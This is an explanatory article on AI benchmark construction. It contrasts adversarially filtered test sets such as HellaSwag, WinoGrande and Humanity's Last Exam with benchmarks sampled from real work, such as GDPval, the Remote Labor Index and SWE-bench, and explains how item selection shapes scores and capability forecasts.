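# Adversarially filtered and naturally sampled benchmarks in forecasting AI capability

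## What a benchmark score measures and why the choice of items matters

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing AI systems, with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, safety researchers use them to judge what a model could do if misused, and forecasters plot the scores against time to estimate when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work. All of these uses depend on which tasks the benchmark's builders chose. Some builders try candidate questions on existing models and discard the ones the models can answer. Others collect tasks that people were already doing, often for pay, and include them regardless of how easy they are for models. A model can fail nearly every question on the first kind of test and still be able to do most of the paid work in the same field.

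Each question or task in a benchmark is an item. David Rein, a researcher at METR, a Berkeley organisation that measures AI capabilities, explains in episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that researchers have the system try the items and count how many it gets right. The score is usually that count as a share of all items, so it is an average over the items that someone chose. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is mathematical reasoning in several steps, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. People read the score as evidence about the task population, the far larger set of items that the test could equally well have contained, rather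 than just about those particular problems. For a benchmark of freelance programming, the task population might be all the paid programming projects on one site in a year.

If the items are a random draw, the step from items to population has a simple mathematical form. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, supposes that the n questions of a test come at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". The observed average s then estimates the average over the whole population. When every item is simply right or wrong, the standard error of that estimate (the typical size of its chance error) is

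√( s(1 − s) / n ).

If a model gets half of 100 items right, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. With 2,500 items and the same score, the standard error is 1 point. Adding items reduces only this sampling error. If the builder picked items by a rule that favours hard ones, the standard error at 2,500 items is still 1 point, but the score estimates the model's average on items picked by that rule rather than on the whole population of items.

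Benchmarks rarely draw their items at random. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items and 7.0% used only random sampling. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Builders more often wrote items by hand (43.3%) or took them from an older benchmark (42.6%). The source of the items also affects what a score measures. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with larger numbers.

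### Two ways of choosing items

A naturally sampled benchmark takes its items from tasks that people do anyway, without regard to whether models can do them. Suppose a freelance site has 10,000 finished spreadsheet jobs on file and a benchmark builder picks 200 at random. A model that could do 70% of all the jobs will get about 140 of the 200 right. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) approximates a random sample with tasks constructed from the representative work of professionals in 44 occupations.

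An adversarially filtered benchmark (or filtered benchmark) keeps items because existing models failed them. Suppose the builder takes the same 200 jobs, runs the model on them and keeps only the 60 it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers again, it now scores 0%, although neither its ability nor the work has changed. A model whose failures decide which items stay is called a screening model, and the choice of screening model matters a good deal. A rival that also does 140 of the 200 jobs, but fails partly different ones, might get 30 of the 60 right and score 50%, even though the two models did equally well on the full set.

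*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a real gap of this sort in legal multiple-choice questions. The filter was meant only to remove items that a model could answer from the options alone. It ran until the model Haiku 4.5, with the question hidden, picked the right option on 20.4% of the remaining items. GPT-5.6, which took no part in the selection, got 51.5% of the same items right with the question hidden. GPT-5.6 is also the newer and stronger model, so the filter's dependence on Haiku may not explain the whole difference.

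Filtering and natural sampling are the ends of a range, and many benchmarks mix them. One of several criteria for including a programming task in BigCodeBench-Hard is that fewer than half of a panel of models solve it. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly and then went through a further review. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) distinguishes such filters from human review and from fixed rules, whose outcome doesn't depend on any model. For SWE-bench Verified, human reviewers removed badly specified items from a set of real faults in public software projects.

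Closer still to the natural end is a set of ten research questions from Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*. Each arose in one of the authors' own mathematical work. They tried about 20 candidates on models beforehand, and failure by the models was not among their listed criteria. They did want proofs of roughly five pages or less, because of the technical limits of current systems, and they tested the extra questions to probe the boundary of what models could solve. So models had some influence on the set even here. (Abouzaid and colleagues decline to call it a benchmark, partly because ten questions are too few. By Miller's formula, a model that solved half of them would have a standard error of 16 points.)

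A test can also be hard even if no model was used to make it. Olympiad problems are hard because a committee sets them to stretch gifted school pupils, but that doesn't settle whether they are hard for machines, and people have guessed badly about this before. Rein gives an example from the years just before the electronic calculator, when offices paid human computers to multiply ten-digit numbers. Someone judging by the price of that labour would have expected machines to take a very long time to catch up. When models do badly on an expert-written test that no model helped to select, we learn something new about the models, whereas part of a low score on a filtered test is there because the builder selected questions that models got wrong.

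Fixed rules can also severely restrict a population. Li audited ten widely reused benchmarks from link prediction, recommendation and search, and found that seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have covered. The effect on rankings was modest where Li could measure it. On one benchmark, restoring the missing candidates reversed the order of two models in one of 15 comparisons, and only on one of two metrics.

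### Floor, saturation and the logit scale

As models have improved, their average scores on MMLU have approached the benchmark's ceiling. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

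Benchmark scores barely reflect real differences in ability at the floor, where nearly all models fail, or at saturation, where nearly all succeed. For example, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable.

Saturation is common, though how common depends on how it is measured. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on 60 language-model benchmarks with the standard error of that gap. By their index, 29 of the 60 are highly saturated. The index classifies benchmarks this way rather easily because it uses the square root of the number of items as the sample size, so a test of 2,500 items is treated as if it had 50. If the top five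 models on such a test score between 86.5% and 90%, it counts as highly saturated, even though an ordinary standard error would clearly separate the first from the fifth. The index also includes benchmarks on which the top models cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

A wide range of difficulty delays saturation but does not prevent it. METR's task suite includes tasks that take from a few seconds to about 30 hours. METR uses it to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When Claude Opus 4.6 began to solve some of the hardest tasks, the suite could no longer set a reliable upper limit on the estimate, and Lee gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice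 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

Between the two ends, percentages still squeeze differences unevenly, and analysts often convert them to logits for that reason. The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln( p / (1 − p) ). A score of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6; 10% and 1% give the same numbers with a minus sign. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4. Going from 98% to 99%, which halves the failures, adds 0.7. Ho and colleagues build their model of benchmark scores on this scale:

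score = σ( α(C − D) ),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns a logit back into a percentage. Take α = 1 and let a model gain one unit of ability. If it starts level with the benchmark, its score goes from 50% to 73%. If it starts at 1% it reaches only 2.7%, and if it starts at 95% it reaches 98%. On the logit scale all of these are steps of exactly 1.

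A score of exactly 0%, which a screening model can get by construction, can't be converted to a logit. The formula also takes 0% and 100% as the limits, while the real limits of MMLU are about 25% and 93%. GPT-4 is 2.6 logits above GPT-2 on the raw scores and 4.3 above it after rescaling to the real range, so skipping the rescaling understates the progress by more than a third.

### METR's complaint about adversarial selection

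*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measurements, argues that benchmarks are "often adversarially selected", meaning that their builders favour tasks on which the models of the day do badly compared with people, and that this biases any comparison between the two. A footnote gives HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. HellaSwag tests everyday common sense by having a model pick the likeliest continuation of a short passage. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 academic questions, and its makers rejected questions that leading models answered correctly.

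The spreadsheet jobs show how the bias works. Suppose skilled people get 95% of all jobs right and their errors are independent of the model's. On the 200 randomly drawn jobs, people score 95% and the model scores 70%, a gap of 25 points. On the 60 jobs the model failed, people still score about 95% but the model scores 0%, so the gap grows to about 95 points. A reader who mistook those 60 jobs for a representative sample would think the model useless for spreadsheet work. The jobs a model fails are probably somewhat harder for people too, which would narrow the gap but not bring it back to 25 points.

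Kwa and colleagues make the point in one sentence with two examples, and they say "often" without counting the benchmarks it applies to. They also acknowledge that their own suite is not a random sample of work. Still, there is a decent reason to filter. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* as a harder test because leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, which left little room to measure further progress. Rejecting questions that models can already solve is a quick way to restore that room. Bean and colleagues, who argue for representative sampling, also recommend items that probe known weaknesses of language models, such as their sensitivity to small changes of wording. Filtering becomes a problem when someone reads the score as the share of a job that a model can do, or as a fair measure of the gap between the model and people.

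### Three uses of a score

The harm a selection rule does therefore depends on how the benchmark is used. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the time-horizon work, describes predicting capability trends and understanding today's models as separate difficulties. The host of AXRP calls them forecasting and "nowcasting", and Rein answered that even nowcasting is an open question, on which people inside METR disagree. Many people also use benchmarks to find out what models cannot do.

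To measure how capable models are now, a benchmark needs items in roughly the proportions in which they occur in the task population. A filtered score can sometimes be corrected to reflect those proportions if the builder kept records. In the invented example, the screening model solved the 140 jobs that the filter removed and failed all 60 that it kept, so its score on the full set is 140 out of 200, or 70%. To correct any other model's score, someone would have to run that model on the removed jobs too.

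Extrapolating a trend requires a different kind of benchmark, one that measures the same thing over several years without early models scoring near the minimum or later ones near the maximum. A constant bias does less damage here. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope of their trend than in the time horizon of any single model, because a set of tasks that happens to be too hard lowers the estimates for all models together. That argument applies to chance differences in which tasks were sampled, but it is weaker for a filtered benchmark. Filtering lowers the scores of the models used for screening more than those of their successors, so the bias can change over the period that the forecaster wants to measure.

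Studying what a model cannot do requires many examples of its failures. If a model fails 2% of the 10,000 spreadsheet jobs, a random sample of 200 will contain about four failures, too few to show a pattern. Filtering, which here means running the model on all 10,000 jobs and keeping only those it fails, yields about 200 failures, enough to sort by type and study. The model scores zero on the filtered set, but that isn't a problem for this purpose. However, nobody could tell from those 200 jobs alone whether the model fails 2% of all the jobs or 40%.

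## How benchmarks are built by removing what models can solve

The spreadsheet example used the simplest possible filter, which runs one model once and keeps the jobs it fails. Since 2018, benchmark builders have developed more elaborate filters. Some replace wrong answer options that a model correctly rejects, and some delete whole questions. Others have people write questions while testing them on a live model, or rebuild an entire task until models do badly on it.

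### SWAG and HellaSwag

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "adversarial filtering" for a way of choosing wrong answers. Each of its 113,000 questions gives the start of a video caption, such as a woman taking a seat at a piano, and four possible endings. The right ending is normally the one from the real caption. When people write wrong endings by hand, they leave patterns in length and word choice that a model can learn to spot without understanding the scene. *SWAG* therefore used a language model to generate 1,023 wrong endings per caption and a filter to choose among them.

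In each round of filtering, the program makes a new random split of the captions, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trains a classifier on the training set to tell real endings from generated ones. In the test set, it finds the easy wrong endings, those that the classifier rates below the real one, and replaces up to two per caption with endings from the pool that the classifier rates higher. The classifier combined four small models that could detect only style, and its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance over the rounds. Crowd workers then reviewed the surviving endings, and the builders dropped any that a worker called gibberish or preferred to the real one.

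This procedure replaces wrong options rather than deleting questions that a model gets right, so a question can only become as hard as the pool of options allows. This limit mattered once Google released BERT, a much stronger language model, later in 2018. BERT reached 86% on SWAG, and Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT still got 74.8% when they hid the start of the caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words inside each ending, against 25% for guessing. They then reran the filter with BERT as the classifier. Its accuracy levelled off at roughly 75%, because BERT could recognise even the best of the old generator's endings. With endings from GPT, a newer generator, its accuracy fell below 30%.

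HellaSwag used GPT to write endings and BERT-Large to filter them, and added passages from the how-to site WikiHow. In the last step, workers saw six endings for each video caption, and the builders replaced any machine-written ending that a worker found realistic. This raised human accuracy on the caption questions from 60% to 94%. It also raised BERT's accuracy on them from 25.5%, about chance, to 51.7% in the finished test set.

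### AFLite

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", deletes whole items from an existing set, so nobody has to generate replacements. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it for pronoun puzzles. In the classic example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model has to say which of the two "it" refers to. Crowd workers wrote 77,000 such questions, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. The filter then went through these steps:

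1. **Learned representations.** A language model turns each item into a list of numbers. Sakaguchi and colleagues first tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 6,000 of the items and threw those away. RoBERTa then converted the other 47,000 once and for all, which keeps the later steps cheap.
2. **Repeated random splits.** The program picks 10,000 of the remaining items at random and trains a weak classifier on them, one that can only add up the numbers with different weights. The classifier predicts the answers to all the other items. The program does this 64 times, with a new split each time.
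3. **Predictability score.** For each item the program computes

   score = correct predictions / all predictions,

   counting only the classifiers that did not train on that item.
4. **Removal threshold.** The program deletes the 500 items with the highest scores, provided they score at least 0.75.
5. **Stopping rule.** Steps 2 to 4 repeat on what is left until a round turns up fewer than 500 items above the threshold, or fewer than 10,000 items remain.

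In the first round, each item is outside the training sample in about 50 of the 64 splits, so it becomes a candidate for removal when about 38 of those 50 classifiers get it right. Guessing between two options would get about 25 right. The process ended with 12,282 items after more than 60 rounds. It would also have stopped at 10,000 items, but it never got that low, so it must have stopped because too few predictable items were left.

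The classifiers are deliberately weak, because an item that a simple classifier can answer from patterns in other items probably contains a clue that has little to do with reasoning. One deleted pair described a monkey that loved the balls and ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" or "dull". A model can solve it just by matching the pleasant word to the liked object.

An item can also be predictable because it is easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory of AFLite in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* and applied the method to SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% on the full set to 77.8% on the filtered one. Le Bras and colleagues accept that the method may remove genuinely easy items along with the flawed ones.

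They also tested whether repeated filtering produces a harder set than a single pass. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the items left after a single model removed the most predictable ones in one pass, and 62.6% on a set of the same size left by the full procedure.

### Writing against a model: Adversarial NLI

AFLite can only select from existing questions, whereas in model-in-the-loop writing, people write new ones while a model answers them. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method for natural language inference (NLI), the same kind of task as SNLI. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a sentence to which that label applied. The model predicted the label, and the worker saw its probabilities. If the prediction was correct, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later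 ones. Two other people then checked each sentence the model got wrong, a third broke ties, and only confirmed failures went into the test sets.

The opponent changed with each round:

- **Round 1:** a single BERT-Large model that had trained on SNLI and a similar set, MNLI.
- **Round 2:** several copies of the stronger RoBERTa, which had also trained on a fact-checking set and on the data from round 1. The program picked a copy at random for each turn, so that workers could not just learn one model's quirks.
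- **Round 3:** RoBERTa copies that had trained on the round 2 data as well. Passages now came from news, fiction, speech and how-to articles in addition to Wikipedia.

Fooling the model became harder after the first round. The average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 in the first round to 6.4 in the other two, and the share of sentences confirmed as model errors fell from 18% to about 8%. But repeated tries make a confirmed error much more likely. If every try has an independent 8% chance of producing one, ten tries produce at least one 57% of the time. In round 2, the model's label matched the writer's on 83% of all sentences, and none of these could enter the test set.

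BERT scores 0% on the round 1 test set because the set contains only items it got wrong. The RoBERTa copies score about 20% on the test sets built against them, which is below the 33% expected from guessing. Their score is above zero because the copy being tested is not always the copy that failed the item. BERT's errors in round 1 were rarely near misses. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) reports that BERT gave the correct label an average probability of only 10% to 13% on these items, depending on the item type.

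### Screening expert questions: Humanity's Last Exam

Nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists wrote the questions for Humanity's Last Exam, which offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract them. Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on a panel of models. Questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts. About 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly went on to human review. The 70,000 attempts probably weren't all on different questions, since contributors could revise and resubmit. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding answer options.

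A short-answer question passed the filter only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question, the format used for 24% of the exam, could also pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. If six models guessed independently and at random on a question with five options, all six would be wrong with probability 0.8⁶, or 26%. Requiring every model to fail would therefore remove about three quarters of such questions, while allowing one correct answer would keep 66%.

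Phan and colleagues give this rule in an appendix, but in the main text they require the models to do worse on average than random guessing. With six models and five options, the two rules give the same result, because one correct answer among six models is 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing. With the four-model panel, one correct answer is 25%, so the question passes under the appendix's rule but fails under the main text's.

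Human review followed in two rounds. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees scored each question from 0 to 5 and sent comments to its author. In the second, the organisers and the most careful reviewers picked the final set. The scoring guide gave a low grade to basic questions that models happened to get wrong, so a question could be rejected even if every model got it wrong. The same grade covered questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or the ability to run code, which the models didn't have.

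The filtering continued after release. An early version of the paper describes 3,000 questions. The organisers then invited the public to find errors, and they looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it. They checked those questions by hand and deleted the ones that were easy to find online. In April 2025 they finalised the public set at 2,500 questions.

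Phan and colleagues considered deleting the questions that the screening models got right on a later run, but decided against filtering that strongly, so those models have low scores rather than zeros. The organisers also planned to update a second version, HLE-Rolling, regularly with corrections and new questions, to give researchers a benchmark to use when models approach the ceiling of the original. The original's 2,500 questions stay fixed, but HLE-Rolling changes, so a score on it means little without the date of the version and the names of the models that screened its newer questions.

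### Hardening whole tasks, and voting out easy questions

BIG-Bench Extra Hard replaces the 23 tasks of an older reasoning test, BIG-Bench Hard, on which the best models had scored above 90%. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) call their method "semi-adversarial". They chose two reference models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model that reasons at length before answering, partly because both were fast. They drafted a harder version of each task, ran both models on it, and kept making it harder or replacing it until both scored below 70%.

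One old task asked for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False". Kazemi and colleagues first made the expressions much longer, which had no effect. They then read the model's answers and found that it was passing the whole expression to Python. In the final version, parts of the expression are statements in words or mathematics that the model must first judge true or false, so a single line of code no longer solves it. For most tasks they used only the models' scores as feedback, but they designed this one to block a method that one model was using.

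This filter applies to whole tasks rather than single questions. A task on which a model scores 65% still counts as hard enough, and the questions the model answered correctly stay in. The filter therefore selects against the reference models much less strongly than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded a short-answer question if any model answered it correctly.

MMLU-Pro's filter is weaker for a different reason, which is that its screening models were small. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removed the 5,886 MMLU questions that most of its eight screening models could answer. Those models had between 6 and 13 billion parameters and came from only four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Yi). A filter that removed whatever GPT-4 could answer would have left very few questions.

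Much of what makes MMLU-Pro harder than MMLU came after the adversarial filtering, from at least two other changes. Wang and colleagues added harder science problems from three other sources and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options, raising the usual number of options per question from four to ten. Experts then reviewed the answers, with Gemini 1.5 Pro flagging options marked wrong that might be right. The finished set has 12,032 questions.

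### What makes a filter strong or weak

| Benchmark | Screening models | What triggers removal | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | four small style models, combined | classifier rates a wrong ending below the real one | program swaps the ending |
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large | classifier sees through a wrong ending | program swaps the ending |
| WinoGrande | 64 weak classifiers per round, using RoBERTa's representations | at least 75% of predictions correct | program drops the item |
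| Adversarial NLI | one BERT, later RoBERTa copies | opponent answers correctly | writer tries again |
| Humanity's Last Exam | four or six leading models | one correct short answer, or two correct choices | author revises or gives up |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | two Gemini models | either model scores 70% or more on the task | builders harden or replace the task |
| MMLU-Pro | eight small models | more than four answer correctly | builders drop the item |

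How severely a filter screens items depends on both the number of models and the number of correct answers needed to remove an item. Suppose every model has a 30% chance of answering an item correctly, and the models' errors are independent. If a single correct answer removes the item, it survives six models with probability 0.7⁶, or 12%. Under MMLU-Pro's rule, it survives eight models 94% of the time. *LIME* (2024), a test for models that read images, used ten models and dropped items that six or more answered correctly. *ProactiveBench* (2026), another such test, used 22 models and dropped items that at least six answered correctly on the first turn. The same 30% item would survive *LIME*'s filter 95% of the time and *ProactiveBench*'s 31% of the time. Real models tend to succeed on the same items, especially within a family, so eight related models filter less than eight independent ones.

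The strength of the screening model also affects how hard the filtered benchmark is. When Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI with representations from an older, weaker model, RoBERTa's score fell from 92.6% to 78.9%. With BERT's representations it fell to 71.4%, and with RoBERTa's own to 62.6%. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, repeated the filtering with 18 screening models on test items only. Most models score between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest screening model. The ranking of the models also depended heavily on which model had done the filtering.

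Authors usually name the screening models in a section on "dataset construction", "collection" or "filtering", but searching for "stump", "too easy" or "reference model" is often a faster way to find the rule. The appendix can matter even when the main text seems clear, as the two multiple-choice rules of Humanity's Last Exam show. Comparing the number of items before and after filtering gives a rough idea of how strong the filter was. WinoGrande kept about a quarter of its items, and one part of ProactiveBench shrank from 4,856 items to 1,095.

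**Number of attempts.** More attempts by the model make the filter stricter. An item the model solves 30% of the time survives one attempt 70% of the time but five attempts only 17%, if one success removes it. More attempts by the writer let more items in, since each new wording is another chance to hit a weakness. Nie and colleagues give the limit on writers' attempts in their annotation details. The number of model attempts may appear as runs or samples per question. If a paper mentions neither, it probably used one run. If the screening model has a low but non-zero score in the results table, it has probably changed some of its answers since the screening, unless the rule allowed it a few correct answers.

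When builders only drop items, the remaining items are a subset of a known pool, so anyone with the discarded items can correct a score for the filter, as in the spreadsheet example. Sakaguchi and colleagues made this possible by releasing some 31,000 of the problems that AFLite removed. The correction isn't possible when builders rewrite items, because the final questions were never in the original pool. Readers can check for rewriting by searching a benchmark's description for "revise", "iterate", "modify" and "replace". Rewriting can also make a filter stronger, because a writer who sees how the model solved a question can change the question so that method no longer works.

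**Human checks before or after filtering.** Models tend to "fail" questions whose official answer is wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions models fail also collects these errors. A human check done before filtering examines a set in which they are rarer. Of the benchmarks in the table, only WinoGrande had its main human check first. *LIME* focused its check on the questions that none of the ten models could answer, where errors were most likely. GPT-4V screened these questions, and people then examined those it judged sound. Most benchmark papers include a diagram of the construction process, which normally shows the order. How thorough the check was is harder to find and is often described in the instructions to reviewers. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, told reviewers they did not have to verify an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes.

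## How benchmarks are sampled from real work, and what is left out

People who build benchmarks from real work still have to choose whose work to include and drop whatever won't fit into a test. For GDPval, OpenAI paid professionals to write tasks based on their own jobs. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, bought finished projects from freelancers. For SWE-bench, academic researchers collected fixes from public software projects. None of these groups ran individual tasks on a model and kept only those it failed, but the Remote Labor Index excludes one whole kind of work because models were already good at it.

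### GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay (five in most cases). They identified the mainly digital occupations using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. GPT-4o classified each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to tasks that O*NET rates as frequent, important and relevant. OpenAI describes this threshold as a starting point. Workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

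For each occupation, OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, accepting fewer than 10% of applicants. The recruits wrote tasks modelled on things they had produced at work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them.

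Using the same number of tasks for every occupation is convenient, but it doesn't reflect how much work each occupation accounts for. General and operations managers earn a total of $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion, yet each occupation has 30 tasks in the set, so an unweighted average counts them equally.

The paper describes no step that removes a task because a model could do it. Models did help check submissions, by flagging tasks that had little to do with the occupation, weren't done mainly on a computer, lacked files, or looked too simple, such as those that take five minutes. Writers could overrule these flags, and at least three people then reviewed each task. Flagging simple tasks selects mildly for difficulty, since five-minute tasks fill much of many people's working days. The experts estimated that the shortest task in the full set takes 15 minutes and the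 median takes 4 hours.

For grading, other professionals from the same occupation rank unlabelled deliverables, some by models and one by the expert. A comparison takes over an hour on average, and two graders agree 71% of the time. The blinding is imperfect. For example, Grok sometimes named itself in its work. The standard is also demanding, because a usable deliverable loses if the expert's is better. When further experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, about half of their ratings were "acceptable but subpar". The best model in the 2025 paper won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

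### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) chose freelance work as the task population for *Remote Labor Index* and mapped it using the 64 categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They first excluded the categories that didn't suit a standard test. The number that remained is a little unclear, because the main text gives 43, the appendix gives 45, and the appendix's list of 18 excluded categories would leave 46.

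Mazeika and colleagues posted a job for each eligible category and paid freelancers for samples of past work, including the brief, the input files and the finished product. The 358 freelancers they hired supplied 550 projects at an average price of $41. A few dozen more projects came from elsewhere, mostly work found online and used with permission. After several rounds of review, 240 projects in 23 categories remained. The original work took over 6,000 hours and was worth more than $140,000.

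Each freelancer had completed 89 earlier jobs on average and supplied about 1.5 of those. Mazeika and colleagues don't say that the jobs were chosen at random. People asked for a sample of their work may well send something they are proud of, in which case the projects would be more polished than the average job.

They compared the length of the projects with that of 275 jobs by 60 randomly sampled Upwork freelancers, and the average time matched. Their comparison of the types of work is weaker because they classified Upwork's category names instead of its jobs, and they acknowledge that the jobs lean more towards software.

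For a forecaster, the rule about writing matters most. Mazeika and colleagues excluded Upwork's Content Writing category and related ones because AI could already do many of the projects, which would therefore "not provide much information". None of the final 23 categories comes from Upwork's writing group. They add that they never excluded an individual project from another category because current models could solve it. There was thus no screening model, but a judgement about what models can do still shaped the sample, and at a low score such a judgement can matter a lot. Suppose writing made up 10% of freelance projects and an agent could do 60% of it. An agent that completes 2.5% of everything else, the best result in the paper, would then complete about 8% of the whole. (The best score on the benchmark itself had reached 16% eight months later, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can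 now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.)

Three evaluators judge each AI deliverable against the freelancer's by majority vote. They ask whether it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version and whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. A somewhat less attractive result can pass, whereas in GDPval it would probably lose. Evaluators have up to 20 minutes, take 11 on average, and stop early if they find a fatal flaw. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's mistakes become harder to spot.

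### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

GitHub is a site where programmers share code. Users report faults or request features there as "issues", and programmers propose changes to the code as "pull requests". Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular projects written in the language Python. They then applied fixed rules in two stages:

1. The project must have accepted the change, and the change must resolve a reported issue and edit the project's test files. This left 11,407 candidates.
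2. The software must install and run, and at least one test must fail before the change and pass after it. Jimenez and colleagues also dropped tasks whose tests call a function that the change itself had introduced, because nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks.

Neither stage involves a model or a judgement of difficulty. Jimenez and colleagues write that benchmark tasks must be challenging enough to stump existing models, but they did not test for this when selecting tasks. Even so, the best model in the original results solved only 1.96% of the tasks.

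Even so, the rules changed the mix of work. The web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib each supplied 18% of the pull requests, but Django supplied 37% of the final tasks and matplotlib only 8%. Pull requests are more likely to pass the rules when a project links its fixes to issues and writes tests for them.

A model receives the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes its own change. To succeed, the change must pass the project tests that the original repair fixed, without breaking those that already passed. Nobody judges whether the project's maintainers would have accepted the code, so the standard is narrower than a client's or a colleague's.

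SWE-bench Verified is a smaller, human-checked subset of SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 random SWE-bench tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was removed if any of them had a serious objection. They usually objected that the description was unclear or that the tests might reject a correct solution. This removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540.

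OpenAI then kept as many as possible of the tasks that the developers thought would take more than an hour, and chose the rest at random to reach 500. This step favoured hard tasks, but it removed only about 40 tasks in total, so it can't have changed the set much.

The developers' objections had a far larger effect on difficulty, in the opposite direction. The developers had estimated that about 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, would take over an hour. Only 45 of those (12%) are in the final set, while about 37% of the shorter tasks survived the check. The check was meant to remove unfair tasks, but it also removed most of the long ones, perhaps because long tasks are harder to describe completely and to test fairly.

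Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe what remains for the research group Epoch AI. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, 87% are bug fixes, and only three would take more than four hours. Brand and Denain put this down to the selection rules as well as the human check, since a change that comes with its own tests is likely to be a small, isolated repair. They call the result "a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding". (They also estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still faulty, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".)

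### Filters that remain without a screening model

All of these benchmarks are limited to tasks that someone can do on a computer without outside help, and that the builder can grade and is allowed to share. Each requirement excludes some real work.

The computer requirement excludes manual trades and also parts of other occupations. Registered nurses are one of GDPval's 44 occupations, but the benchmark covers only nursing tasks done on a computer. The Remote Labor Index excludes local photography for the same reason.

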